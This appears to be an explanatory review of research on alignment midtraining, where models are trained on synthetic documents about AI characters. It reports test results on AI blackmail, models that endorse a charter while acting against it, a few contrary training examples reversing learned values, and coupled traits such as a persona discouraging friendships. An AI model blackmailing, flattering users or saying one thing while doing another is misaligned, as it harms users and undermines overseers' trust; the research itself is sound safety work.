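On the chat tests, both copies that had read documents did at least as well as the one that had read none. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behavior more efficiently from later training. Consistent with this explanation, the smaller model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. If the explanation is right, the documents teach a model to distinguish good conduct from bad, and later training determines which it adopts.

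OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. They used only one kind of document, mostly fictional scenarios in which an AI makes a choice, and added it only after pretraining. The 340 million tokens used may have been too few. The later stages included no safety training, which made the documents' effect easier to isolate but also meant that no feedback was designed to select the behavior they described. The experiments therefore tested whether the documents work alone, while most developers would also want to know whether they work with safety training.

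### Documents followed by training that supports them

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's reasoning and state of mind. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the two kinds of training worked better together than either alone.

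Several differences could explain why Anthropic's documents had a larger effect than OpenAI's. Anthropic's documents described one character in depth and gave its reasons, and the later reinforcement learning rewarded similar conduct. The models and tests also differed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say which mattered.

Even in Anthropic's experiments, the model didn't fully adopt the character. It gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar problem with Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions trained on documents could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. For many weeks, the team got no positive result from midtraining, which often damaged the model's abilities. Midtraining eventually helped on most of their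 alignment tests, while chat demonstrations helped on all of them.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tries to prevent this gap by introducing the assistant's character at the start of pretraining. A generator added short reflections to about 10 percent of the documents, each commenting on the text in the first person as an assistant with a constitution. On moral dilemmas unlike those in training, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them only near the end. In a smaller model with less training, the difference was about 4 points. Adding the reflections late worked at least as well for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

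The advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training with answers written in the same character. Most of it disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts. But when the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21 percent as often as it did after full training. A model without the reflections never cited it.

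*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* concludes that post-training can't install values a model did not learn in pretraining. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the main experiments used one kind of post-training on small models and measured values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed options.

### When later examples point the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training is less supportive. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, read 190 million tokens of training text that included one set or the other. The copies then trained on 8,192 examples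 in which both approaches led to the same choice.

In test cases where the approaches disagreed, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. So the documents had determined how each model interpreted identical examples, as in the experiment with cheese preferences. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 examples, or 2 percent of the set, that favored the opposite approach. After that, the first copy followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

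The 164 examples that outweighed so many documents were the only ones in the set that distinguished between the two approaches, and they all favored the same one. A model that treats training data as evidence should give them a lot of weight. This is dangerous in practice because real feedback contains mistakes. If raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one in the few cases where the two differ, those cases could reverse what the model learned from the documents. The change would also be hard to notice, because in conversation the altered model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

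Another experiment tested whether documents can teach a behavior that no later example shows. This time every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller in both models when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of documents, teaching behavior that nobody can demonstrate.

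The documents also had less effect with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without written reasoning, the documents made charter-following choices about 34 percentage points more common after supervised training but only 8 points more common after reinforcement learning. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues note that they ran most conditions only once and that AI companies may have better methods.

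### Traits that come in bundles

Documents can also link one trait to another. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained two open-weight models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and a third loves owls and acacia trees.

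After this formation stage, the models never or almost never showed either of each character's two behaviors. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 demonstrations of only one behavior. The other also appeared, in 23 to 93 percent of responses to questions designed to bring it out. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began telling users to let their friendships drift away. The same fine-tuning without the earlier documents didn't produce the second behavior.

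The links were fairly specific. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on a similar behavior, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the linked behavior at most 10 percent of the time. Links could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led to whisky recommendations in 64 percent of responses, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

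This suggests a way for developers to add a trait that is hard to reward. They could write documents about an assistant that admits its mistakes in arithmetic and supports human oversight, then reward the admissions, which they can check. If the link between the two traits holds, support for oversight should become more common too. Kutasov and colleagues give a similar reason for using constitution documents. They hoped that fine-tuning on some parts of Claude's character would bring out the rest.

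But unwanted traits can spread in the same way. If most of the humble assistants in a model's training text are also servile, rewarding humility may strengthen servility. Developers who test only the model's current behavior could miss such a link. In these experiments, the second behavior appeared in none of 100 samples, but it appeared 45 to 56 percent of the time when a system prompt asked for the first. Such prompts are therefore an easy way to look for linked behaviors before training. When the researchers knew about the second behavior, they could also train the model to unlearn it in advance, and it then stayed at 0 percent.

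*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) separates traits in another way, using midtraining to teach a model how to treat data marked with a special tag. The model was then fine-tuned on tagged examples of risky advice written in German or a Shakespearean style. The language or style carried over to other contexts, while the method suppressed the spread of misalignment, though inoculation prompting worked better overall.

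Two features of the coupling experiments limit what they imply for feedback. The instructions for generating the documents made some links stricter than they usually are in ordinary text. For instance, they stated that anyone who prefers another animal to the owl also prefers another tree to the acacia. The second stage also used demonstrations rather than feedback. Even the first behavior was almost absent after training on the documents, so feedback on the model's own replies would have had little to reward. Developers would first need a prompt or a few demonstrations to make it appear.

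### Describing, performing and recognizing a behavior

Documents, demonstrations and repeated feedback each require people, or other models, to be able to do something different:

| Method | Someone must be able to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Describe the behavior and the reasons for it | The model learns to talk about the behavior without showing it |
| Demonstrations | Perform the behavior | The model copies a surface habit |
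| Repeated feedback | Recognize which attempt is closer to the behavior | The model learns to look closer without being closer |

A person who can't perform a behavior may still recognize progress toward it. The robot arm in *PrefPI*, for example, needed only preferences between its own lifts. Progress is much harder to recognize in dispositions, although *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits can improve alignment in other contexts too. Feedback also depends on the starting model producing attempts that differ in the right way.

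Demonstrations avoid that dependence, but their quality matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. The model that drafted the advice had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 times as high.

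Demonstrations can also teach a model to overuse a behavior. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on examples of asking for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification about questions such as "What is 1+1?" The team had better results when they mixed in ordinary chat data and searched the whole set of examples for patterns that appeared too often.

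In both companies' experiments, the demonstrations usually came from a language model given extra instructions, which the researchers removed before training. The instructed model could therefore already produce the behavior, and training made the behavior appear without the instructions. This is useful, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of adding a behavior that no prompt can bring out. People would have to write demonstrations of that behavior themselves.

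People sometimes lack the experience to write examples of the missing behavior. They can write a calm reply to the message "We are retraining you tomorrow," but nobody knows from experience how to work alongside a thousand copies of oneself. A careful writer could still describe how an assistant in that situation should think, and for traits like this a description may be the only place to start. The experiments with the charter suggest adding worked cases to the description wherever possible, and later including examples that distinguish the trait from others the system is likely to learn instead.

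*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative objection to using documents. It argues that a capable model might recognize synthetic stories as fabrications and come to distrust the people who wrote them. Commenters reply that there is no evidence of this so far, and that developers could tell the model what the stories are for. One cites research in which a source's stated reliability made little difference to how well models absorbed synthetic documents. The author agrees that the evidence for the objection is weak, but notes that alignment pretraining uses hundreds of times more synthetic text than that research did.
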